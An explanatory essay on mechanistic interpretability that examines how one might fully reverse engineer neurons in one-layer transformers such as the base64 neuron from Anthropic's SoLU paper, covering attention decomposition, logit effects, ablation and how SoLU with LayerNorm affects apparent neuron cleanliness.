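# Reverse engineering the one-layer neurons reported in Anthropic's SoLU paper

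## The open problem and the neurons the SoLU paper reports

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to reverse engineer neural networks by working out what computation their trained parameters carry out. Much of the difficulty in language models is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2022, described a very small language model in which a few neurons looked much easier to interpret. One seemed to fire on base64 text, the random-looking strings that turn up in web links. That December Neel Nanda, who had worked on the paper before leaving Anthropic, published a list of open problems for newcomers. In one of them, he directed readers to the paper to look for such neurons.

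### The parts of a one-layer transformer

A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. "Trending" may reach the model as "Trend" followed by "ing". At every position the model predicts which token comes next.

The model first looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding, which is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) treat the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream is the running sum of the embedding and whatever the other parts of the model have added, and it does no processing itself.

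A one-layer model has two such parts, an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. The attention block consists of several heads, which move information by reading from the residual stream at one position and writing to it at another. Heads can only move information forwards through the text, so the model's computation at the fiftieth token can depend on the first forty-nine tokens but not on the fifty-first.

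The MLP block works on each position separately. It contains the neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron has an input vector *w*_in and an output vector *w*_out. In an ordinary transformer, the model takes the dot product of *w*_in with the residual stream *r*, applies an activation function *f*, and multiplies *w*_out by the result. The neuron therefore adds *f*(*w*_in · *r*) *w*_out to the stream. The model then multiplies the final residual stream by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

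In a one-layer model, only a rescaling step and the unembedding come after the neurons, so all a neuron can do is raise some logits and lower others. In a model with forty layers, a neuron in an early layer feeds into thousands of later neurons, and finding out what it is for means tracing its effects through all of them.

SoLU (softmax linear unit), from the 2022 paper, is the activation function *x* * softmax(*x*). Its designers hoped it would make individual neurons correspond to properties of the text that a person can recognise.

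### What Nanda asked for

In Problem 1.4 on his list, Nanda recommends the SoLU paper as a source of further ideas and gives an example: "can you find a base64 neuron?" Taken alone, this is a search task that somebody could complete by feeding base64 strings to a small model and noting which neurons activate.

The problems just before it are much more demanding. Problem 1.1 is to see how far one can get in "really deeply reverse engineering" a single neuron of a one-layer model. Problem 1.2 outlines a possible method. The researcher picks a neuron that seems to represent some feature, meaning a property of the input, and works out from the embedding and the attention heads which direction in the residual stream should signal that feature. The researcher then compares this direction with the neuron's actual input vector. If the two agree, the neuron's weights explain why it fires. If they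 differ, either the guess about the feature was wrong or the neuron is also doing something else. Nanda warned researchers to check that a simpler mechanism, such as a plain association between one token and the next, could not do the same job.

He chose such small models because their inputs and outputs can be read directly, with little room in between for complications to build up. He conceded that nobody ultimately cares about toy models, but he defended studying them, partly by pointing to induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a sequence seen earlier in the text. Researchers first found these heads in two-layer models without MLPs and later found them in every model they examined. He also thought that small models would teach people which tools and intuitions work. He saw the largest gap in the understanding of MLP neurons, and wrote that as of December 2022 nobody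 had published an example of a fully understood transformer neuron.

This is in tension with the SoLU paper. Elhage and colleagues had argued that an interpretable neuron in a one-layer model amounts to an interpretable rule of behaviour from input to output. They concluded that they could now reverse engineer a full one-layer transformer, having previously managed this only for models without MLPs. Perhaps they meant that it was now possible, but they had certainly not done it. A later Anthropic team that included several of them was more guarded. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) called a one-layer transformer with a standard MLP, in some sense, the simplest language model "we profoundly don't understand".

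Nanda trained and released twelve toy models, with one to four layers, for people to study. At each depth, one model has only attention, one has MLPs with GELU, a common activation function, and one has MLPs with SoLU. The two one-layer models with neurons are called solu-1l and gelu-1l, and he suggested a third, solu-1l-pile, trained on a different collection of text called the Pile. The weights are still on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where Nanda's *SoLU_1L512W_C4_Code* drew about 23,000 downloads in one month. The page for its GELU counterpart, Nanda's *GELU_1L512W_C4_Code*, also offers the initial weights and checkpoints from during training, so a researcher could study how a neuron forms. The two models started from identical weights and trained on the same data in the same order. None of these is the model in the SoLU paper, though, so explaining a base64 neuron in solu-1l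 would not explain the similar one Anthropic reported.

The *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, a public record volunteers have kept of who is working on what, lists nothing under "Existing Work" or "Currently Working On" for problems 1.1 to 1.8. People were still using the sheet in May 2025, the date of an entry for problem 1.9, and many rows on other topics link to finished papers. A second copy of the list, *Toy language models*, also shows no attempts at 1.1, 1.2 or 1.4. This suggests that nobody took up the problem as Nanda posed it and reported a result there. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because people have to add themselves to the sheet, and a researcher who studied a one-layer neuron for other reasons would have had no cause to do so.

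### Four neurons and the evidence for each

The SoLU paper discusses one-layer models briefly. It names three neurons and describes only the first in more than a clause.

That first neuron appears to fire on base64 text. Base64 is a way of writing arbitrary data using only upper- and lower-case letters, digits and two symbols, and the result looks random. Elhage and colleagues print passages on which the neuron fires, along with its logit weights, the amounts by which it raises or lowers each token's logit. It raises the logits of mixed-case gibberish fragments and lowers those of pieces of ordinary English words. They interpret the neuron as predicting more base64 when the text is already base64. The passages come from running the model on text and the logit weights from multiplying its weight matrices, so their agreement is some evidence for this interpretation. But they don't show how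 the neuron behaves on other random-looking strings, such as passwords, file hashes or video identifiers. Gibberish is a sensible prediction after those too, so a neuron for random-looking characters in general might produce much the same passages and weights.

The second neuron responds to text in capital letters. The paper uses it as an example of what the human judges saw when they rated neurons, showing passages with each token shaded by how strongly the neuron fires. The paper does not give the neuron's logit weights, so it does not show whether the neuron raises the logits of capitalised tokens, as one would expect.

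For the third neuron there is only a description: a number followed by a comma, as in numbers of four or more digits. Because a transformer cannot look ahead, a neuron that detects the whole pattern can fire no earlier than the comma, and would presumably help predict the digits after it. A neuron that fires on the "12" in "12,500" would instead help predict the comma. The description fits both. It also leaves unclear whether the neuron fires when a comma follows a number for some other reason, as after the year in "In 1997, the company".

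The fourth neuron responds to hexadecimal, which is base-16 notation with the letters a to f standing for the digits above nine. The 2022 paper later gives it as an example of a neuron in a small model that seems to split into several in a larger one, such as a neuron just for the character "3" in hexadecimal text. That passage doesn't give the small model's size. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared their own findings with three neurons from Anthropic's one-layer SoLU models, and listed them as base64, hexadecimal and all-capitals. No example passages or logit weights have been published for the hexadecimal neuron, so its inclusion here rests on its discoverers' word.

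### The "die" neurons belong to larger models

The best-known neurons in the SoLU paper are probably the ones for the word "die". Three neurons fire on it, one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans, and none of them fires on the English verb. Elhage and colleagues saw many neurons of the form "token X in language Y" and proposed treating them as a neuron family, a set of near-copies that differ only in X and Y. Someone following problem 1.4 might naturally add these to the list of one-layer neurons to look for.

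The "die" neurons, and the neurons that distinguish the character "<" in Python code, in chat logs and in HTML, are in the early layers of larger models. Right after the one-layer neurons, the SoLU paper turns to models with 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers, and takes the rest of its examples from those. A one-layer neuron is attractive because its whole effect can be read off the logits. That isn't possible for an early neuron in a deep model, which acts mainly by informing later layers. The paper also gives some reason to expect coarser neurons in a small model. In another of its examples of splitting, a small model has a single neuron for tokens that look English but are German in context, while a larger model has separate neurons for particular words, including "die".

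### What a full explanation would have to include

"Fully understood" is vague. For a neuron in a one-layer model, a full account would describe which text makes the neuron fire and which similar text does not, trace the firing to particular weights in the embedding, the attention heads and the neuron's input vector, and give the effect on the next-token prediction. It would also establish whether the neuron does something unrelated. This last part is the easiest to skip, because the strongest examples of a neuron's firing may all be of one kind while the weaker ones are of another.

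As a precedent for this work, the SoLU paper cites two papers on curve detectors and the seven lines of evidence for them. Curve detectors are neurons in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges at particular angles. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the seven lines of evidence and suggests that they would work for other features too. Most of them have a counterpart for text.

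| Line of evidence | What the researchers did for curve detectors | Counterpart for a one-layer language model |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Optimised an image to make the neuron fire, and got curves | None that works well, since text comes in discrete tokens |
| Dataset examples | Looked at real images that made the neuron fire strongly and moderately | Passages from the whole range of firing strengths |
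| Synthetic examples | Drew curves, straight lines and corners to order | Generated base64 strings, plus near misses such as hexadecimal |
| Joint tuning | Rotated images until one neuron fell silent and its neighbour took over | Relevant only if the neuron has a family |
| Implementation | Read a curve-detecting algorithm off the incoming weights | Nanda's problem 1.2 |
| Use | Checked that later neurons for circles and spirals draw on the curve detectors | The effect on the logits |
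| Handwritten circuit | Set weights by hand and got neurons that behave much the same | Hand-set weights that fire on the same tokens |

The evidence in that middle column took considerable work. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) separated several claims that people often conflate: that curves cause the neuron to fire, rather than merely accompanying what does; that it responds to many kinds of curves; and that it has no meaningful second function. To test the last claim, Cammarata sorted by hand more than 800 images from every level of activation, without seeing how strongly the neuron had fired on each. Strong firing went with curves but was rare, and the neuron fired at least weakly in about 11 per cent of cases. When the team weighted each level of firing by its contribution to the neuron's average output, clear and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent, less than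 the top examples alone would suggest. The team attributed the rest to labelling mistakes and noisy images, with some grounds, since a closer look at many of the supposedly curveless images revealed faint curves. Even after all seven arguments, Olah and colleagues did not rule out some rare second stimulus.

The team expected the family of curve detectors to take a week, but it took months. In the follow-up, *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the detectors from scratch with hand-set weights, and the artificial neurons responded to drawn curves roughly as the originals did.

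Elhage and colleagues called their look at individual neurons superficial compared with the curve work and did not claim much confidence in most of their interpretations. Of the seven lines of evidence, the paper reports two for the base64 neuron, dataset examples and use, and the examples give little information about weak firing. It reports only dataset examples for the all-capitals neuron and none of the seven for the other two. The paper does not discuss the incoming weights for any of the four, so it does not explain how a neuron that processes one position at a time could detect that it is in the middle of a base64 string.

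## What makes a one-layer neuron fire and how it changes the next token

A neuron in the MLP block can respond to a whole base64 string because the attention heads run first and add information about earlier tokens to the residual stream at the current position. In a one-layer model, earlier text can reach a neuron only through these heads, so a researcher can write out how much each token contributes.

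### From the text to the neuron's input

The number that enters a neuron's activation function is its pre-activation. To get it, the model takes the dot product of *w*_in with the residual stream, but only after passing the stream through LayerNorm. This operation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a learned gain and offset to each entry. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, point out that researchers can fold all of this except the division by σ into the neighbouring weights. In a model with *H* heads, the pre-activation *z* is then a sum:

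*z* = (*w*_in · *e* + *w*_in · *h*_1 + … + *w*_in · *h*_H) / σ + *b*

Here *e* is the current token's embedding, *h*_1 to *h*_H are the vectors that the heads add, and *b* is a constant. Some models also add a vector for each position, which has its own term.

In problem 9.12 of his list, Nanda proposed measuring these shares. The researcher takes passages on which a one-layer neuron fires strongly and works out how much of the pre-activation comes from each head, the embedding and the position. If particular heads dominate, the researcher then checks whether they attend to the expected tokens.

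Measuring how much of the base64 neuron's input comes from the token embedding and how much from the attention heads would show what kind of detector it is. If nearly all of it came from the embedding, the neuron would be responding to fragments such as "zf" wherever they occur, and a simple association between one token and the next could largely replace it. If most of it came from the heads, the neuron would be a context neuron, which fires throughout a certain kind of text.

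The heads' shares divide further, because each head's vector is a weighted sum over the tokens so far. When head *k* attends to a token *t*, it writes a vector *o*_k(*t*), which is the token's normalised embedding multiplied by the head's value and output matrices. The head scales this by an attention weight between 0 and 1. Through head *k*, the token *x*_i at position *i* therefore adds

*A*_k(*i*) × (*w*_in · *o*_k(*x*_i)) / σ

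to the pre-activation, where *A*_k(*i*) is the attention weight. The dot product in the middle doesn't depend on the rest of the passage. A researcher can compute it for every token in the vocabulary without running the model on any text, which gives a list for each head of the tokens that push the neuron up and the tokens that push it down. For a base64 neuron one would expect fragments like "zf" and "Qk" near the top of at least some lists and common English words near the bottom.

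The heads' outputs also reach the logits without passing through any neuron, so a neuron is useful only for what its activation function adds, which is mainly a threshold. For example, one odd fragment in an English sentence, such as a product code, can leave the neuron off, while several in a row turn it on.

### Why the lists are not a lookup table

The attention weights are the hard part. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues had described a one-layer transformer without MLPs as a set of bigrams and "skip-trigrams", patterns in which one earlier token and the current token together raise or lower the logit of some next token. But the model's behaviour can't be read off its weights as a long table of these patterns, because a head's attention weights come out of a softmax and have to add up to 1. A head that attends more to one token therefore attends less to the others.

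Suppose a head's list gives "Qk" a value of 4 and "the" a value of 0, and the head attends equally to one "Qk" and one "the". Ignoring σ, "Qk" contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2. If we add a third token, also with a value of 0, whose exponentiated attention score is eight times that of each of the others, the attention weights become 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and "Qk" contributes only 4 × 0.1 = 0.4.

The researcher Buck Shlegeris argued from this that one-layer transformers can do things that no set of skip-trigrams can. Suppose a text's first token is A or B, its second is C or D, and its third is always Q. The next token is T after ACQ and BDQ, and F after ADQ and BCQ. Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the amounts by which the skip-trigrams for each letter favour T over F, with any constant preference after Q included in *a* and *b*. The first two cases require *a* + *c* > 0 and *b* + *d* > 0, so the sum of all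 four numbers must be positive. The other two require *a* + *d* < 0 and *b* + *c* < 0, so the same sum must also be negative, which is impossible.

Two attention heads can solve it. If B is present, the first head attends almost entirely to B and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to C or D, and writes T for C and F for D. If A is present, the second head attends only to A. Otherwise it writes F for C and T for D.

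Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, tried something similar with trained models. After "John Mary John" the model has to predict Mary, and after "John Mary Mary" it has to predict John. A one-layer model with two heads and no MLP got every case right, while a model with one head gave the two names about equal probability. Skip-trigrams that ignore position cannot solve this task, but skip-trigrams that use position can, although Adhikari holds that no skip-trigrams can. For example, a table could solve it by adding a point for each name in the first two places and subtracting one for the name in the third.

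The attention patterns are better evidence. The second head attends more to whichever of the first two names is not repeated. In a one-layer model, the head's score for one name cannot depend on the other names, so this shift presumably comes from competition in the softmax.

For a base64 neuron, the lists show which tokens count as evidence but not how much each counts in a given passage. A head that attended strongly to Python keywords could leave little attention for a base64 string in the same source file, so the string would contribute little to the neuron's activation through that head. To detect this, the researcher would also have to examine the attention scores.

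### Finding context neurons from the weights

In some heads this competition hardly matters. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) studies first-layer heads in GPT-2 Small that spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on what the tokens are. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, has twelve layers, but its first-layer neurons get their input in the same way as the neurons of a one-layer model.

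Gibson splits each attention weight into a part for position, which is the weight the head would give that position if all the tokens were identical, and a multiplier for the token's content:

*A*(*i*) = pos(*i*) × content(*x*_i) / Σ_j [pos(*j*) × content(*x*_j)]

The split is approximate because LayerNorm mixes position and content. The approximation typically puts about 5 per cent of a head's attention on the wrong positions.

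Tokens compete for a head's attention only through the softmax denominator. When a head spreads its attention widely, the denominator is an average over many tokens and varies little between passages of the same kind. The amount of variation depends on the sum of the squared positional weights, which is 1 for a head that attends to a single position and 1/500 for a head that attends equally to 500. Gibson therefore takes the denominators from one "calibration text" and treats them as constants, so each head's output becomes a fixed weighted sum over the surrounding tokens. Adding up six of the layer's twelve heads gives one number for each neuron and token, which measures how strongly that token pushes the neuron when it appears in the surrounding text.

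Gibson kept the neurons for which at least twenty tokens had a large effect, and reports finding hundreds that depend on context. Neuron 704 separates Commonwealth from American English. "Favour", "centre" and "London" push it up, while "favor", "center" and "Texas" push it down. The neuron did not fire on the calibration text, so Gibson could not have found it by searching that text for passages that activate it. Programming tokens such as "struct" and "const" push several other neurons up. DeepSeek-R1, an AI model, labeled each neuron from its top 50 tokens and was told to leave out neurons dominated by junk tokens. The published list therefore does not show what share of the selected neurons make sense, though Gibson says that most correspond to topics.

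On 1,000 random web texts, the approximation had a median correlation of 0.95 with the true contribution of the six heads, and left a median of 14 per cent of the variance unexplained. This is a good fit, but it doesn't measure how well the method predicts firing, because Gibson replaced the current token with "the" throughout, and a neuron's firing also depends on the real current token and the other six heads.

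The approximation is worse on unusual text. Three of the six heads give extra weight to stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"), so their denominators change with the number of stop words nearby. The method consistently underestimated the input to a religion neuron on passages from the Bible. Programming texts also gave unusual denominators, and Gibson suggests calibrating on a programming text when studying code. The method does not cover models with rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding position, because the relative weight a head gives two tokens in those models can change with the tokens' positions.

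If the base64 neuron works like these neurons, it adds up evidence from the surrounding tokens, with random-looking fragments counting for base64 and ordinary words counting against it. This is an inference from a different model. If it is right, the neuron should respond more strongly some way into a string than at the start, and a single fragment that happens to look English should barely affect it. To test it with Gibson's method, a researcher would have to calibrate on base64 and use a base64 fragment as the current token, because base64 contains stop words only by accident. Many of the strings in web links are short, so heads that attend only to the last few tokens may matter more than the six heads Gibson used.

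### From the neuron to the next token

When the neuron fires with activation *a*, it adds *a* × *w*_out to the residual stream. (A SoLU model has an extra LayerNorm between the two.) The unembedding matrix contains one vector *u*_t for each token *t*, and the neuron's logit weight for *t* is the dot product *w*_out · *u*_t. The neuron therefore changes the token's logit by

*a* × (*w*_out · *u*_t) / σ′

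where σ′ is the standard deviation in the last LayerNorm, just before the unembedding. Elhage and colleagues describe this effect as linear in the neuron's activation, "modulo concerns about LayerNorm".

The base64 neuron raises the logits of mixed-case fragments and lowers those of pieces of English words, and both effects help the model predict base64 text. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax's output, so lowering the logits of the English pieces makes all other tokens more likely. For example, an invented neuron might have a logit weight of +2 for "zf", −1 for "the" and 0 for all other tokens. If it fires with an activation of 1.5, and we leave LayerNorm aside, it changes those logits by +3, −1.5 and 0. The softmax then multiplies each token's probability by *e* raised to the change in its logit and rescales the results so they add up to 100 per cent.

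| Token | Logit weight | Change in logit | Probability before | After multiplying | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "zf" | +2 | +3 | 0.1% | 2.01% | 2.0% |
| "the" | −1 | −1.5 | 5% | 1.12% | 1.1% |
| All others | 0 | 0 | 94.9% | 94.9% | 96.8% |

The neuron makes "zf" about twenty times as likely, but "zf" is still unlikely. If "zf" had started at 10 per cent, with "the" still at 5 per cent, the same firing would have raised it to 70 per cent. The logit weights give the direction in which the neuron pushes, but how far the probabilities move depends on the rest of the model.

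The neuron's own output changes LayerNorm's σ′, but researchers usually ignore this and hold σ′ fixed. Baroni and colleagues measured the resulting error for attention heads in GPT-2 Small. They compared the fixed-σ′ estimate of each head's direct effect with the true effect, which they found by subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and recomputing the logits. Across 1,000 texts, the average error was 49 per cent of the average size of the true effect. After they fine-tuned the model to work without LayerNorm, the error was zero, as expected from the algebra.

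That figure is for heads in a twelve-layer model, so it could be quite different for a one-layer neuron. For small outputs, the change in σ′ shrinks in proportion to the output, so it remains the same share of the neuron's effect. That share depends on how closely *w*_out lines up with the rest of the residual stream. A change in σ′ scales all the other logits together, which makes the model more or less confident but doesn't change which tokens the logit weights favour. GPT-2 has some "confidence neurons" that seem to work mainly in this way, and logit weights would be a poor guide to neurons of this kind. Baroni and colleagues confirmed that GPT-2's confidence neurons are inactive in the versions without LayerNorm.

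### Testing the explanation

A neuron can detect something reliably without mattering to the model's predictions. The usual test is ablation, which means overriding the neuron's activation and measuring how much worse the model predicts. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) ablated a neuron that fires on German text in Pythia 70M, a small six-layer model. They fixed its activation at its average on English text, which removes the information that the text is German but keeps the constant amount the neuron normally adds. The model's loss (its prediction error) on German text rose by more than 10 per cent.

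They also averaged the neuron's logit weights over 188 frequent German tokens and 188 frequent English ones, leaving out tokens frequent in both languages. This is more systematic than looking at the top and bottom of the list of weights. On average, the neuron strongly raised the logits of the German tokens and had almost no effect on those of the English ones. Somebody could run the same check on a base64 neuron, using a set of fragments chosen in advance.

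Part of the German neuron's effect came through later layers, where other neurons completed common German phrases only if the German neuron was active. To isolate the direct effect, Quirke and colleagues ablated the neuron while keeping the later layers' outputs fixed at their values from a normal run. A one-layer model has no later layers, so any rise in loss comes through the logits and the final LayerNorm. A researcher who models both correctly should be able to predict the effect of ablation at every token.

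Their work also shows why the ablation is worth running. They found 229 neurons whose activations, at some point in training, distinguished German from English with an F1 score of at least 0.85, where 1 is perfect, but ablating most of them had no noticeable effect on the loss. Ablating a useful base64 neuron should raise the loss on base64 and leave it nearly unchanged elsewhere. The rise might still be modest, because no model can reliably predict the next characters of a random-looking string. The neuron can at most move probability away from English and towards plausible base64 fragments.

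Researchers can test what makes the neuron fire by editing the text. The judges in the SoLU paper saw snippets where a neuron fired strongly, so they could see it fail to fire on the supposed pattern only if that happened in the same snippet. As Elhage and colleagues acknowledge, the judges might therefore not notice that a neuron responds to only some cases of the pattern. For base64, one could cut tokens from the start of a string to see how many are needed for the neuron to fire, swap one fragment for an English word, or encode the same data in hexadecimal. The formula for token contributions predicts how much each edit should change the pre-activation, so these edits also test the proposed mechanism. Swapping whole tokens is safest, because changing one character can alter how the tokeniser splits the rest of the string.

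Editing by hand only covers a few cases. In problem 1.8, Nanda asks whether a regular expression (a pattern for matching text) or some other code can match a neuron's behaviour over a large amount of text. The obvious expression for base64 matches a long run of letters, digits, "+" and "/". With a minimum of twenty characters, it would also match "internationalization" and most file hashes. It would also label the first few characters of a string as base64 based on later characters, which the model doesn't have yet. The code should therefore use only the text so far.

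The mix of test text also affects how selective a neuron appears. Quirke and colleagues used equal amounts of German and English, but base64 is rare in ordinary text. Suppose it makes up one token in a thousand, and a neuron fires on 97 per cent of base64 tokens and 1 per cent of all others. Base64 would account for 99 per cent of the neuron's firings in a test with equal numbers of base64 and other tokens, but only about 9 per cent in ordinary text.

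## How SoLU makes neurons look clean and what it hides

In a GELU model, a neuron's activation depends only on its own pre-activation. GELU is roughly *x* × sigmoid(1.7*x*), and the model applies it to each neuron separately. SoLU replaces the sigmoid with a softmax over all the neurons in the layer. If *x*_1 to *x*_n are the neurons' pre-activations at one token, neuron *i* gets the activation

SoLU(*x*)_i = *x*_i × exp(*x*_i) / Σ_j exp(*x*_j)

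The fractions add up to 1 across the layer, so one neuron's fraction can increase only if the combined fraction of the others decreases. With four neurons, (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) because the first neuron's fraction is 95 per cent, while (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25).

Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, explains why this competition should produce cleaner neurons. If a model spreads a feature over many neurons, each of them probably fires for other features too, so identifying the feature requires the activations of the whole group. This is harder when a few neurons suppress the others, so training favors giving the feature its own neuron.

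Examples with four neurons exaggerate how easily one neuron dominates the softmax. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, a neuron with a pre-activation of 4 would keep less than 3 per cent of its value if all the others were at 0. It would need a pre-activation of about 7.6 to keep half.

### The second LayerNorm

In preliminary experiments, Elhage and colleagues found that models using SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30–50 per cent smaller, with larger models losing more. Superposition means storing more features than there are neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. If language models rely on it, Elhage and colleagues would expect this loss, because a model that can't spread its features has to drop some.

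The team then added an extra LayerNorm between SoLU and the neurons' output vectors, and the loss in performance disappeared. Each SoLU model, from 1 layer to 64, performed like a baseline model 0.95 to 1.05 times its size. The team had added the LayerNorm to fix the scale of the activations and make training easier, but later came to believe that it worked at least partly by allowing superposition again.

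LayerNorm divides a vector by its standard deviation, so multiplying the whole vector by a constant beforehand makes no difference to the result. The softmax denominator is the same for every neuron at a given token, so it cancels:

LN(SoLU(*x*)) = LN(*x* × exp(*x*))

The table shows what this does to some small examples, leaving out LayerNorm's learned gain and offset.

| Pre-activations | After SoLU | After the extra LayerNorm |
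|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| (4, 4, 0, 0) | (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| (1, 1, 4, 0) | (0.04, 0.04, 3.58, 0) | (−0.57, −0.57, 1.73, −0.60) |

SoLU's output for (1, 1, 0, 0) is about one fifth the size of its output for (4, 4, 0, 0), but LayerNorm makes the two outputs identical. LayerNorm can therefore restore a feature spread over several neurons to full size after SoLU shrinks it. This doesn't work for (1, 1, 1, 1), because LayerNorm subtracts the mean and leaves only zeros. The feature has to activate some neurons more than others.

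In the last row, the third neuron fires strongly on top of the weak pattern from the third row. The gap between the first two neurons and the fourth falls from 2 to 0.03, so the weak pattern has almost no effect. Elhage and colleagues suggest that SoLU models have two tiers of features like this. Features with their own neuron dominate whenever they are present, and features spread across several neurons matter only when no single-neuron feature is present.

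Some evidence suggests that the extra LayerNorm doesn't restore everything. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) used a learned linear map to join the early layers of one of Nanda's three- and four-layer toy models to the later layers of another. Feeding SoLU layers into a GELU model raised the loss more than the reverse, and they conjectured that SoLU reduces how much the hidden layers can hold. But joining two copies of the same GELU model also worked less well than joining two copies of the same SoLU model, so GELU models may be harder to join to, which could account for part of the difference.

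### Harder to reverse engineer

The competition between neurons makes it harder to trace a neuron from text to prediction. Nanda expects SoLU neurons to be more interpretable than GELU neurons but harder to reverse engineer, since the softmax mixes the neurons together and the LayerNorm mixes them again. Explaining a neuron's pre-activation in gelu-1l also explains its activation, but in solu-1l the same pre-activation can give a strong or a weak activation, depending on the other 2,047 neurons.

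The effect on the logits changes too. If *a*_i is the neuron's activation after SoLU, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of all the activations in the layer, the model multiplies the neuron's output vector by

*g*_i × (*a*_i − *m*) / *s*

where *g*_i is the neuron's learned gain. As with the other LayerNorms, a researcher can fold all of this into the weights except the division by *s*. The same activation therefore pushes the logits harder when the rest of the layer is quiet.

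This can make ablation misleading. Suppose a researcher sets the third neuron in the table's last row to zero after SoLU but before LayerNorm. That leaves (0.04, 0.04, 0, 0), which LayerNorm turns into (1, 1, −1, −1), so removing the neuron also restores a hidden pattern to full strength. Any change in the loss would reflect both the removal and the restored pattern. Ablating the neuron after LayerNorm avoids the problem because it leaves the other neurons' outputs unchanged.

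It is also unclear which number to call the neuron's activation. Elhage and colleagues and Nanda all interpret the value between SoLU and the LayerNorm, though Nanda isn't sure this is the right choice. That value includes the softmax denominator, which has no effect on what the model predicts. SoLU neurons may therefore look clean partly because they are examined at a point where the spread-out features are temporarily small.

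### The survey of 600 neurons

To measure whether SoLU helped, Elhage and colleagues had three of the paper's authors judge neurons without knowing which kind of model each came from. The sample included 60 random neurons from each of ten models, a SoLU model and an ordinary one at 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. For each neuron, a judge spent one or two minutes on about 20 passages where it fired strongly, and marked it interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest firings.

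From 1 to 40 layers, the judges marked about 35 per cent of neurons as interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60 per cent in the SoLU models. A gap that large at four sizes in a row is unlikely to be chance. At 64 layers, the figures were 33 and 42 per cent, a difference of about five neurons out of the 60 judged per model, which could easily be chance.

The team later added a caveat to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about this measure. A neuron's strongest examples show only whether it responds to one thing when it fires strongly. The team had hoped that neurons that were clean at strong activations would usually be clean at weaker ones too, but further experiments made them doubt this, particularly for models designed to have clean strong activations. They now think the measure is probably a poor guide for choosing between architectures, which is what they had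 used it for.

All three judges rated about 60 per cent of SoLU neurons interpretable, but one judge found a larger effect because they rated only about 20 per cent of the ordinary neurons interpretable, compared with the other two judges' 40 per cent. This judge seems to have been less willing to ignore weak firing. SoLU shrinks weak activations, and the judges saw the values before LayerNorm scaled them back up, so a judge who penalised visible weak firing would favour SoLU for that reason alone. The larger effect therefore doesn't show that SoLU does better under a stricter standard.

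The team also tested a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU. It scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model, so the LayerNorm may account for some of the improvement.

### Looking at weak activations

Elhage and colleagues also looked at weaker activations, though less formally. They took a variety of neurons that seemed interpretable and collected passages from the whole range of firing strengths, both before and after the extra LayerNorm. After the LayerNorm, many more of the passages were unrelated to what the neuron seemed to detect, especially among those where it fired weakly.

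One author then looked more closely at a single neuron that responded to the words "left" and "right", especially before a body part, as in "left arm". He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Among the weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it, as expected if the LayerNorm were restoring spread-out features. However, he checked only one neuron and knew which examples came from before the LayerNorm and which from after. The team acknowledged that the results might be biased but thought the effect was too striking not to be real.

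At a 2023 hackathon, Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues looked for the same thing in solu-1l, following another of Nanda's open problems (*Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*). They searched for neurons with small activations before the LayerNorm but a large effect on the loss after it, and found no distinct group of them. They also picked out tokens where the MLP block mattered but no neuron stood out, and found that the LayerNorm did not scale these up more than others. They reported no compelling evidence for the hypothesis but left the question open, warning that they had not carefully checked their results.

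I wouldn't expect the first test to find much even if the hypothesis is true, because when a feature is spread over hundreds of neurons, each one may have only a small effect. The second test checks the hypothesis more directly, and its negative result is some evidence against it, at least in this model.

### Why sparse activations are not enough

Bricken and colleagues report that Anthropic tried a stricter version of SoLU, without a LayerNorm to undo it, and went as far as training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. The neurons in these models still responded to several unrelated things, even though the models have no superposition because they cannot spread a feature over several neurons.

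They explain this with a model whose single neuron is either on or off. The text contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, each followed by a different token. The loss is −ln of the probability the model gives the correct token.

If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time. The rest of the time it guesses among three tokens, for a loss of ln 3, so the average loss is (3/4) ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes two features.

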